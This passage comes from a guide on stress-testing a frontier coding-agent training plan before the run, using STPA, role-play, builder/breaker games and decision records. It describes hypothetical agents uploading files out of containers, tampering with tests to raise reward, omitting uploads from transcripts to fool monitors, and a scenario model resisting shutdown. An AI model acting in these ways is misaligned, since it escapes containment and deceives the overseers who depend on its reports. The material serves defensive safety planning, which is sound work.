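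The order of work may also influence what people find. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two techniques in industry, one that considers risk at the start and one that leaves it until the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The two techniques did not differ in how productively people found high-priority threats, so the larger number partly reflects more work. It still makes sense for a group with one morning to decide which harms matter most before filling in any table.

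### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The Mars Polar Lander's software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface of Mars during its descent. Sensors on the landing legs had given false signals as the legs unfolded, and the software treated these as a touchdown. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) notes that such signals were expected but that the software's requirements didn't mention them. No part had broken, so a search for failing parts would probably have missed the problem.

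STPA is a search for flaws in how a system is controlled. A controller is any person, team or program that gives orders to something else, and feedback is the information it gets back about the result. A controller also has a process model, which is its representation of whatever it controls. The lander's software was a controller with an incorrect process model, which showed the craft as landed while it was still in the air.

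The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned won't accept, and hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, with orders pointing down and feedback pointing up.
3. They go through the orders and work out how each could lead to a hazard.
4. They write causal scenarios explaining why this might happen.

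Leveson and Thomas have strict rules for wording hazards. A hazard should describe the whole system rather than a faulty part, and it shouldn't contain the word "unsafe", because readers can't tell from that word what is wrong. It also has to be something the designers can influence. Engineers can prevent a nuclear plant from releasing radioactive material, but they can't control the wind. A list of more than about ten hazards is probably too detailed.

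### The order to pause a run

The order to pause training is a good place to try the method because the coding-agent plan is vague about it, saying only that the head of the run may pause training if serious problems arise. Two losses are enough for a short example: damage to people or computers outside the company (L1) and lost training time (L2). The matching hazards are that the run affects computers outside its containers (H1) and that it stands idle without good reason (H2).

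The next step is the diagram. The table version has one row for each controller and one for the security engineer, who does not control anything.

| Controller | What it controls | Orders | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the run | Training system | Pause, restart | Flags, after the training team's morning review |
| Training system | Agents | Assign tasks, score results, adjust the model | Transcripts and test results |
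| Agents | Programs in their containers | Edit code, download packages | Output of the programs |
| Contractor | Containers and package mirror | Replace tasks, change settings | The mirror's log |
| On-call security engineer | Nothing | None | Automatic alerts |

According to Leveson and Thomas, drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to make flaws obvious. One of their examples is feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it, which is the security engineer's situation. The head of the run can stop training but hears about trouble only on working mornings. The table also shows that the mirror's log goes to the contractor, so the company depends on another company for its best evidence of an upload.

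An order can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or out of sequence, or end it too soon or keep it going too long. Leveson and Thomas state that these four categories are provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which the order would be unsafe. The analysis has to specify those circumstances because nobody would include an order in a design if it were always harmful.

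In the table below, a pause lasts until training restarts. Each row also reverses the unsafe action to give a rule for the plan.

| How the order is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Rule for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The head of the run doesn't pause training while agents are uploading files to the mirror | H1 | Training must pause when agents upload files |
| Given, with harm | He pauses training, including the monitoring, while agents are still finishing tasks | H1 | Monitoring must continue until every agent has stopped |
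| Given, with harm | He pauses training while agents are working normally | H2 | Training must not pause while agents are working normally |
| Too late | He pauses training more than X minutes after the first upload | H1 | Training must pause within X minutes |
| Ended too soon | He restarts training while the mirror still accepts uploads | H1 | Training must not restart until somebody has tested the mirror |
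| Kept going too long | He leaves training paused after staff have repaired and tested the mirror | H2 | Training must restart promptly after a successful test |

The plan has only one line on stopping, which doesn't settle any of this. Somebody now has to choose X, and if X is 30 minutes, reviewing flags once a day is not enough. The rules about pausing also conflict in practice, because staff often can't tell at two in the morning whether agents are working normally. STPA reveals the conflict, but the company has to decide how many needless pauses it will accept.

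The row about ending a pause too soon has a real counterpart in OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber evaluations four days before its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A plan is incomplete if it covers who may stop a run but not who may restart it and on what evidence.

Leveson and Thomas advise against deleting a row like the first just because there is a safeguard, such as the "sealed" containers. The safeguard may not work as intended, and nobody would want the unsafe action to happen even if the safeguard worked.

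### From an unsafe order to its causes

For the last step, the analyst takes one unsafe action and works backwards. Why might the head of the run not pause training while agents are uploading files? The handbook groups the possible reasons for a controller's behaviour under four headings, which translate to this case as follows:

- The controller is out of action. He has turned off his phone for the night.
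- The rule for deciding is poor. The plan doesn't define "serious problems", so he waits for proof of damage.
- Another controller has given a bad order. An executive has told him that the run must finish on schedule.
- The process model is wrong. He still believes that the mirror is read-only and takes the alert for a mistake by the monitoring model.

Wrong beliefs often come from poor feedback, so the analyst also has to trace the feedback. The alert may have gone only to the security engineer, or the monitoring model may not recognise an upload in a transcript.

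In another kind of scenario, the order is correct but doesn't stop the agents. Suppose the head of the run answers his phone and pauses training at once. The training system stops adjusting the model, but the contractor's containers keep running, and the agents inside them carry on with their tasks. Nobody raised this in the invented session, where people discussed who could give the order. An engineer could test it in October by pausing a small trial with an older model and harmless tasks, then checking whether every container stops.

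Leveson and Thomas warn that the most common mistake at this stage is to list single causes, such as "phone off" or "alert delayed". That brings back the weakness of FMEA, because the analyst no longer sees how causes combine. A proper scenario connects them. For example, agents upload files on Saturday night, the alert reaches an engineer who thinks she isn't allowed to stop the run, and the only person who is allowed to is asleep and would have doubted the alert anyway.

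This step still depends heavily on imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. An invented example can show where STPA makes people look, but it can't prove that STPA finds more than discussion does.

### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, including HAZOP and a variant of FMEA, and that in all of them STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more. The additional scenarios often involved software, or accidents in which nothing had failed. They also write that STPA took much less time and money.

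In the most interesting comparisons, an accident had already happened but the analysts didn't know about it. Leveson and Thomas say that in some of these, only STPA revealed the cause. This is a good test, because there is a real failure to find and the analysts can't rely on hindsight. But the handbook gives no numbers or details of the studies, and Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates. A perfect record across many evaluations is a reason to ask who chose the systems and how experienced each team was.

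A better reason to prefer STPA for a model plan is that several of the failures described earlier involved working equipment and people who followed the rules, as when OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert and decided that the run could continue. In STPA, a sound decision based on poor information is an ordinary case of a wrong process model. FMEA and HAZOP analysts look mainly for failures and deviations, so they would have to extend their methods to cover it.

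### Use by AI developers

Published evidence suggests that AI developers make little use of any of these methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and a developer that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 47%. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because the policies concentrate on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores cover only written commitments, so they don't reflect any searches that developers carry out in private.

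*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that developers' policies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but don't describe a systematic method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says the use of established hazard-analysis techniques on frontier AI "remains comparatively limited". The second paper appeared in February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so developers may have changed their practices since.

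Researchers have done more, though mostly on paper. Mylius cites case studies in which Rismani and colleagues (2024) applied STPA to narrow-purpose AI systems, and argues it would suit frontier AI too. He recommends a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat. If they already worked in system safety, they would need a few weeks to learn the method. They would interview staff who know the system, and the developer would then compare their findings with its existing list of risks and add up the cost.

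Mylius's main evidence that this takes a manageable amount of effort comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the incidents had already happened, which makes it easier to recognise the defects that mattered. One of the two people who wrote Google's account also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Mylius also appeals to the rule that late fixes cost far more, but Menzies and colleagues failed to confirm it.

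A developer that starts preparing in September for a run in November doesn't have five months for the analysis. A full analysis would have to start when planning starts and continue as the plan changes. But STPA doesn't have to cover everything, and Mylius suggests concentrating on the losses that matter most. Before the exercise on 13 October, two people could analyse just the orders to pause and restart the run, and perhaps the permission to use the mirror.

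Even this work is better done before the session, because filling in cells is slow and ten people would spend most of the morning watching one person type. The organiser can bring the finished tables and ask the group to criticise them, preferably after the silent writing, so that the tables don't limit anyone's ideas. The security engineer may then object that a row is wrong, or the contractor's engineer may notice that the diagram lacks a connection she set up herself.

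### When nobody has designed the behaviour

A serious objection to using these methods on AI is that an agent acquires its behaviour in training, not from a developer's design. An engineer analysing a brake knows what each part is for and how it can fail, but before the training run there are no parts inside the model to list, and no specification describes what it will do with an impossible task.

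This counts heavily against FMEA, at least for the model itself. "The agent behaves badly" is not a useful failure mode, and any score for how often it happens would be made up. Leveson and Thomas make a similar complaint about older methods in general. They argue that assigning probabilities to failures makes sense only if the failures follow a statistical pattern, and that the failures of software and people don't.

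The developer designs most of what surrounds the model, including which computers the agent can reach, who runs the mirror, where the alerts go, and who may stop the run. All of this exists on paper before training. STPA doesn't need a finished design, because it can begin with one controller, one order and one thing to control. The analyst also doesn't have to assume that anyone in the diagram obeys orders, and can treat the agent as a controller whose decisions are unknown and work out what would happen if it used each of its permissions in the most harmful way.

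The reward is part of the design too. In STPA terms, giving the agent a high score is a control action by the training system, and it can be unsafe in some circumstances, such as when a program passes the hidden tests only because the agent tampered with them. A group could have examined the thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o the same way, by asking when a user might approve of an answer that is bad for them.

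This reply is convincing for permissions and decision rights, but it has limits. The analysts draw the diagram from the plan, so even careful use of the four categories will miss connections that the plan's author didn't know about. Agents may find such connections, for example through an undiscovered flaw in the mirror's software. Assuming the worst about the agent also makes almost every permission look dangerous, so the group gets a long list of hazards and little basis for judging which are likely.

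The analysis of the reward stops short as well, because it can't predict what else the agent would learn from being rewarded for tampering.

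## Playing the part of a model that does not exist yet

To narrow down a worst-case list of hazards, the group needs a more specific picture of what the agent will be able and inclined to do. Nobody can observe either before training, so the organiser has to supply assumptions. She can forecast the agent's abilities from earlier models, ask a person to play the agent, or have two sides argue on paper about what kind of model would defeat the plan.

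### Low, central and high

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

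Suppose the invented developer's last coding agent had a horizon of 16 hours in late March 2026. The new run ends in late November, 243 days later. If the developer keeps pace with the trend and the horizon doubles every *d* days, the new agent's horizon in hours will be

H = 16 × 2^(243/d)

The forecasts are 38 hours with the slow trend, 64 with a doubling every four months, and 106 with the fast trend. METR cannot check any of them, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

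The group then has to connect these hours to the plan. Say the security engineer suspects that the package mirror has a flaw that would let an agent upload files, and that a skilled attacker would need several months to find it. That is too long a task for an agent to complete half the time, even at the high level. But the run has 4,000 environments, so rare successes matter. If each of 4,000 agents tries once and succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

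1 − (1 − s)⁴⁰⁰⁰

The trend doesn't supply *s*, so the values below are invented guesses of the kind the engineer would have to make.

| Level | Time horizon | Chance for one agent | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 4% |
| Central | 64 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 33% |
| High | 106 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 98% |

At the low level, the developer might reasonably keep the shared mirror and put a reviewer on call. At the high level, it should expect an upload, and giving each environment its own copy of the mirror looks much more sensible. The true chances of an upload are probably somewhat lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same attempts and fail together. Still, the facilitator can run the same inject at each level and ask at which level the group would stop accepting the plan. The finding can then include the level at which it starts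 to apply.

A trend in ability doesn't show what a model will be inclined to do, since an agent may be able to exploit a flaw and never try. One way to deal with this is to change the assumption about inclination and follow the consequences. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this with *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid AI progress. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional company learns that its most capable model has aims nobody intended, and shuts it down. In the group's alternative version, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the model resists. But this version also changes another main assumption and several smaller ones, including how difficult it is to give an AI the intended aims, so readers can't tell how much of the new outcome comes from the resistance. In an exercise, it is better to change one assumption at a time.

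### A person in the agent's place

The AI Futures Project also runs exercises in which somebody plays the AI. Steven Adler did this in one of them. His *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a dozen people around a conference table, including people playing a US President and a chief of staff, and one man representing the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

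Dice determined the character's values. It wasn't evil, but if it had to choose between its own survival and what was right for humanity, Adler was to choose its survival. This is a useful device, because the player's private opinion about AI doesn't settle what the AI wants. For the coding agent, the organiser could write three cards and have the player draw one:

- The agent uses only permitted routes and gives up on impossible tasks.
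- The agent tries any route that might raise its score, and its transcript shows what it did.
- The agent tries any route and leaves out of its transcript whatever might lower its score.

The cards only make sure that the group considers each case, so the facilitator should play all of them if there is time. A case that appears on one card in three doesn't necessarily have a one-in-three chance of happening.

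Adler admits that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. A coding agent due in November is a less extreme role, but a human player still brings human motives to it. The player may avoid a move that would embarrass the colleague who designed the containers, or choose a dramatic one to make the exercise more interesting. OpenAI's agents kept working on tasks that had no solution, but a human player gets bored, and few would propose the same failed attempt two hundred times. So if the player's agent stays in its container, the group has learned almost nothing about the trained agent. Finding a way out is more informative, because somebody can check whether the plan allows it.

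The evidence for role-play comes from predicting people's decisions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices alike did terribly when the researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When people took on the roles and dealt with one another, their group decisions predicted the real ones much more accurately. This is a reason to have participants play the head of the run, the on-call engineer and the contractor in the Saturday-night scenario, but it is not evidence that a person can play the agent accurately.

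Playing the agent may still change how somebody reads the plan. Avin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people with identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on their role. A training engineer who has to earn points as the agent might notice a shortcut that she missed when she designed the reward.

### Who decides what happens next

When the player announces a move, someone has to decide whether it works. War gamers call this person the umpire, and the umpire's beliefs can determine the outcome.

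Avin and colleagues ran their game at over 30 events, with between three and 70 participants. Players took the parts of governments, companies and other organisations over four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. None of the roles the paper lists is an AI system. In the unstructured version, the facilitator decided what followed from the players' actions, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes therefore depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. The three players influenced this outcome, but the facilitator decided how fast technology advanced and what effects their actions had.

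A later version has more rules. Eight players lead the US and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent. A diagram fixes which technologies lead to which, and players roll one die for each unit of "talent" they assign to a project. This makes rulings more consistent, but the diagram now contains the designers' beliefs. Avin and colleagues noticed that cooperation on AI safety was often necessary for every player to do well. That may be true of the world, or it may follow from the rules, and a small number of games under the same rules isn't enough to tell which.

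The game later became known as Intelligence Rising. A journal article about it by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues is based on facilitators' experiences. The facilitators have seen more of these games than anyone else, but they also decided many of the outcomes, so their account isn't an independent check on the results.

A scenario's starting assumptions can determine even more of a game's outcome than the umpire does. RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. In each of the five scenarios, advances in AI have already outpaced governance, and players have to decide what to do immediately and in the longer term. The games show what participants thought they would need in such a crisis, but they can't show how likely the crisis is, because the organisers wrote it into the scenarios.

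In the coding-agent exercise, suppose the player says, "I upload a note to the mirror, an agent in another container downloads it, and the monitoring model doesn't flag it." An umpire who gives each of the three steps a 50% chance will let the whole move succeed about 13% of the time, while one who gives each step 80% will let the same move under the same plan succeed 51% of the time.

The umpire should therefore state each probability before rolling the dice, so that the contractor's engineer can object. If the ruling matters, the group should play out both success and failure. Avin and colleagues end their games with a debrief in which the facilitator reveals anything hidden and players record any disagreement with the rulings. In an exercise on a model plan, the group can use some of those disagreements as a list of things to check, such as whether the mirror accepts uploads.

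### Testing the people around the model

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested that people stand in for the AI systems in debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. The scheme relies on honest arguments beating dishonest ones. People would play the debaters because AI systems were not yet good enough at natural language.

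In one prototype, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge couldn't see, and one of them lied about it. They could draw rectangles to illustrate their points, and each could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater won most of the time. Irving and Askell were wary of this result, because a judge could catch the liar by asking both sides to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar struggles to invent details that fast, but an AI system might not. Irving and Askell also warned that honesty may win only because unpractised debaters haven't learned to lie well.

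Even so, their design avoids much of the trouble with playing an agent. They wanted to study the judge, who would also be human in the real scheme, so the stand-ins only had to give the judge something difficult to judge.

An exercise on a model plan can test the line about monitoring by having a person write the agent's part. Before the session, an engineer writes two transcripts of an agent at work, one containing a disguised upload. The reviewer reads both and says whether she would wake the head of the run. Irving and Askell recommend showing judges a finished transcript, because tone of voice and eye contact can reveal a liar. If the reviewer misses a colleague's amateur disguise, the plan has a weakness whatever the trained agent turns out to be like. If she spots it, the group should be only slightly reassured, because an agent that has practised on thousands of tasks may hide an upload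 better than the engineer did.

Irving and Askell also found that small details can spoil such a test. In a trial debate about computer science, the lay judge chose the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works without a player or an umpire. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about getting a model to reveal what it knows, for instance that somebody has tampered with the sensors people rely on. ARC describes its research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who tries to construct a case in which the strategy works poorly. The breaker only has to describe a model that the strategy could produce and that would behave badly, not predict what training will produce.

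In an invented round about the coding agent, the builder proposes to ask the agent after each task whether it used the mirror for anything except downloading. Reviewers read the transcript, decide what they think happened, and reward the agent if its answer agrees with theirs. The builder expects this to produce an honest agent.

The breaker describes an agent that has learned to give whatever answer the reviewer will believe. Write *h(x)* for the honest answer about task *x* and *b(x)* for the believable one. If the reviewers are right about every task used in training, then

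h(x) = b(x) for every training task x

and both agents earn exactly the same score. They differ only on tasks where the transcript doesn't show the upload, and there the second agent denies it. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point in everyday terms: an AI trained this way has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they think is the truth.

The builder now has the reviewers also check each answer against the mirror's log. The breaker's new agent admits to uploads that the log records and denies any made by a route that no log covers. The builder might then give up on self-reports and propose a separate mirror for each environment. This plan no longer depends on the agent being honest about the mirror, so the breaker has to look for another connection between the containers.

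With two counterexamples and no computing time, the round showed that the agent's own report adds little protection on exactly the tasks where staff can't see what happened. That gave the builder a reason to change the plan. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes how such a game starts with informal plans and objections and becomes formal later. It also says that a breaker who thinks a whole plan is doomed should, if possible, produce a counterexample to illustrate why. This rule suits an exercise held before training, which will mostly stay informal, because it asks for more than a general objection such as "I don't trust self-reports."

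The method's weakness is that the breaker nearly always wins. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that ARC could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of, and that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". ARC accepts this because it is looking for a strategy that works even in the worst case. A developer with a start date can't wait for such a strategy, and a group that treats every counterexample as a prediction will reject every plan.

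Before acting on a counterexample, the group can ask how capable the model would have to be and whether any earlier model has done something similar. The low, central and high levels help answer the first question. For example, predicting what reviewers will believe probably takes less ability than finding an unlogged route out of a container. Neither answer gives a probability, but a failure that needs only low ability and has a precedent deserves attention first.

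The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals after offering prizes for new strategies, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. A developer might likewise find that extra participants mostly suggest familiar ideas. If it keeps a list of counterexamples from one exercise to the next, the breaker can start with those and spend the rest of the time on new ones.

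### Language models as players

An organiser could also give the agent's part to an existing language model. War gamers have tried models as players for several years, and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of models with human experts. The experts were 214 people with national security backgrounds, divided into 48 teams. Each team advised a US president during a crisis near Taiwan, first on rules of engagement and then on how to respond after an autonomous weapon had caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models received the same scenario, and each wrote the discussion for a whole team of six before choosing the team's actions.

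| Model | Actions, out of 21, chosen about as often as the experts chose them |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 9 |

"About as often" means that Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, which does not show that the choices were the same. The discussions were much less lifelike. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when the instructions stressed that players had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing all the players as strict pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

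These models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold better discussions, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the test with pacifists and sociopaths is easy to repeat. If a model makes the same moves with each of the three cards for the coding agent, the organiser shouldn't use it as a player.

More recent games show how much the instructions matter. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses a study in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play out nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (Semafor, 2026), a report on similar games, cautions that the scenarios were extreme and that the researchers did not use the top versions of the models.

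In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, another team reports a different result. Its two AI players led rival nuclear states and avoided war while they could set their own agendas, even after the team gave one side extra weapons. Nuclear strikes began when the team told that side to resolve a border dispute on its own terms. The team doesn't claim to know why its result differed from Payne's, because it ran each version only a few times and let its players write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. An organiser who tells a model to get the highest score by any means should likewise expect it to cheat, and shouldn't count the cheating as a discovery about the plan.

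Panda and Reddie object that language models in war games provide data on language models, not on human behaviour. This is a serious problem for someone studying nuclear crises, but almost an advantage in an exercise on a model plan, where the missing participant is a model. However, the data would come from the wrong model. An earlier agent trained in a similar way may share some of the new one's habits, but it is less capable and hasn't been trained with the new reward. It would also be writing a story about an agent rather than doing the task. Running the earlier agent on a few of the real tasks, in a properly isolated container, would provide better evidence, but that would be a test rather than a tabletop exercise.

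Government bodies are trying out models in games with human players. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University put an AI-powered adversary into a game about an Arctic crisis with NATO defence attachés, to find out whether it could credibly simulate a state (*Playing the Adversary*, 2026). *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published by the CIA, describes games in which intelligence officers try out AI assistants in simulations of their future work. These games are closer to what a developer needs, because a present-day model stands in for a later one and people find out how well their own procedures work with it.

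### Language models as umpires, analysts and critics

Models can also take other jobs in an exercise, such as umpiring. *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of a game about a zombie outbreak in which an AI system was the umpire. A model could apply the same rulings to many runs, which would help a group compare its low, central and high levels. But the problem of the umpire's beliefs would remain. Players can question a human umpire about a ruling in the debrief, but a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its ruling.

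The US Naval War College tried AI as an analyst in Global 21, a war game with over 700 participants. According to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk's *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, staff used an AI system to look for key findings in the game data, kept its findings separate from the human analysts', and then compared the two. The paper reports that such tools can struggle to identify which individual decisions matter and to separate important developments from background noise. A four-hour discussion among ten people produces far less noise, but an automatic summary could still leave out a detail like "I turn my phone off at night", so the human note-taker should stay.

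Language models could also help prepare the exercise. *AgentBnB* (2025), which presents a cybersecurity exercise with language-model support, says that traditional exercises need extensive manual facilitation. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (July 2026) still listed using language models to write scenarios and injects as future work. It suggested smaller models that organisations can run on their own computers, so that sensitive data don't go to third parties. An AI developer can avoid that problem by using its own model.

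A model may be most useful as a critic. After the participants have written their own lists of problems, the facilitator can add one from a current model that has read the plan. The model's criticisms aren't held back by turn-taking or fear of a manager's reaction. Given the harmony that Lamparth and colleagues observed in simulated discussions, it also seems wiser to collect several separate lists from a model than to have it simulate a discussion. There appears to be no published trial of models as critics of model plans, so a developer should count how many of the model's suggestions hold up when checked and how many of those the participants had missed.

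The developer should keep records of the exercise out of the next model's training data, because they can explain, step by step, how an agent might get past the monitoring. Panda and Reddie similarly advise nuclear strategists to consider that models may learn from what they publish.

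## Turning findings into decisions before training starts

The exercise on 13 October leaves the developer of the coding agent with written findings and a corrected list of assumptions, less than three weeks before the run is due to begin. Somebody now has to decide what to do about each finding, or the findings will probably have no more effect than the e-mails in which OpenAI's employees warned their executives.

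### Five ways to settle a finding

| Decision | Example from the coding-agent run | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Each environment gets its own copy of the package mirror | An engineer tries to pass a file between containers and fails |
| Add a test | On day 3, staff give 50 copies of the partly trained agent a task with no solution | The result, compared with a limit chosen beforehand |
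| Watch for a warning sign | An alert sounds if an unknown file appears in the mirror | A planted file sets off the alert, and the on-call engineer pauses a trial run |
| Set a hold point | Training can't start until the separate mirrors and the pause both work | Results of both checks, signed by named people |
| Accept the risk | The head of research accepts that reviewers will miss some cheating | A signed justification that states when it lapses |

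A design change is usually the best choice when one is available, because it can work whatever the agent turns out to be like. But it can also introduce new faults, so the group should question the new line of the plan as hard as the old one. For example, somebody has to keep 4,000 copies of the mirror up to date.

A test suits questions that the developer can answer only by running a model, such as whether the agent looks for a way out when it can't solve a task. The developer should decide in advance which result would stop the run, because people can explain away almost any result once they have seen it. A small test can also miss the problem. If 6% of agents would try to get out, a test of 50 would still find none about one time in twenty, even though a run with 4,000 environments would have about 240 such agents.

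A warning sign needs a response that staff have agreed on and practised, or the alert will only start a discussion. A hold point also needs conditions, because without them it only delays the work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a fairly good hold point that OpenAI set in August 2026. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations provided evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Staff could learn things from the smaller runs that they couldn't learn from a discussion, at less risk than the full run.

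Accepting a risk is sometimes reasonable, but the person who accepts it should have to say why. Under a useful rule in OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, the company documents its justification when it judges a systemic risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. The head of research in the invented case could write that her acceptance ends if anyone finds a transcript that leaves out an upload.

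A company can also settle a finding by lowering its standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. A rival's release might be a reason to take a risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is smaller. The record should therefore list the risk as accepted, not solved.

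### A sample record

The developer could record its decisions on the two findings from the exercise as follows.

| | Uploads to the mirror | Nobody able to stop the run at night |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Separate mirrors, with a hold point | On-call engineer may pause the run without asking, with a hold point |
| Owner | Security engineer | Head of the run |
| Deadline | Friday 23 October | Wednesday 28 October |
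| Closing evidence | Log of attempted transfers between ten pairs of containers, all refused | A pause ordered at 2 a.m. during a trial run, with every container stopped within 30 minutes |
| Who checks it | An engineer from another team | An evaluator |
| If the deadline passes | The run doesn't start | The run doesn't start |
| Reopen if | The contractor changes the mirror's settings | The rota or the training system changes |

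A real record would give people's names instead of job titles, so that readers know whom to contact. The American guidance on emergency exercises similarly recommends an improvement plan that gives each corrective action a responsible agency and a completion date. The lines on closing evidence and missed deadlines go a little further than that guidance, and much of the record's usefulness comes from them.

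Closing the first finding requires evidence from somebody who has tried to write to the mirror. The contractor's confirmation that the mirror is read-only would not be enough, because the developer already had that assurance in March, and relying on it was the fault the group found. Somebody other than the finding's owner should judge the evidence, since the owner is the head of the run and wants to start on time.

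The line on missed deadlines determines who has to persuade whom. If the run starts by default, the security engineer has to convince busy managers to delay it. If it waits by default, the managers have to produce the evidence or sign an acceptance of the risk, so the company can start on 2 November with a finding open only if someone has signed for it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

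A safety case extends this record-keeping to a whole run. It is an organised argument, with evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. Safety cases usually concern deployment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. But researchers at Anthropic included training in their 2024 sketches of safety cases. They wanted a clear, checkable argument that would ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system, and thought a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

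In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

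The written argument covers three layers of protection, according to 卜 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- Alignment training: staff and AI agents look for faulty training environments that would reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- Containment: teams repeatedly attack the isolated environments and the infrastructure around them, and store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.
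- Monitoring: a system catches known kinds of misbehaviour and sends priority alerts with a fixed time limit for a response.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds two details relevant to a group attacking the plan for the coding agent. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since the model might learn to hide its intentions from them. Staff should also attack every service the model could access during training, such as a cache of internet pages, and that would include a package mirror.

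The guidelines then describe a procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety argument.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team replies to it.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
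5. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The senior leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence.

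### How much a dissenting report can do

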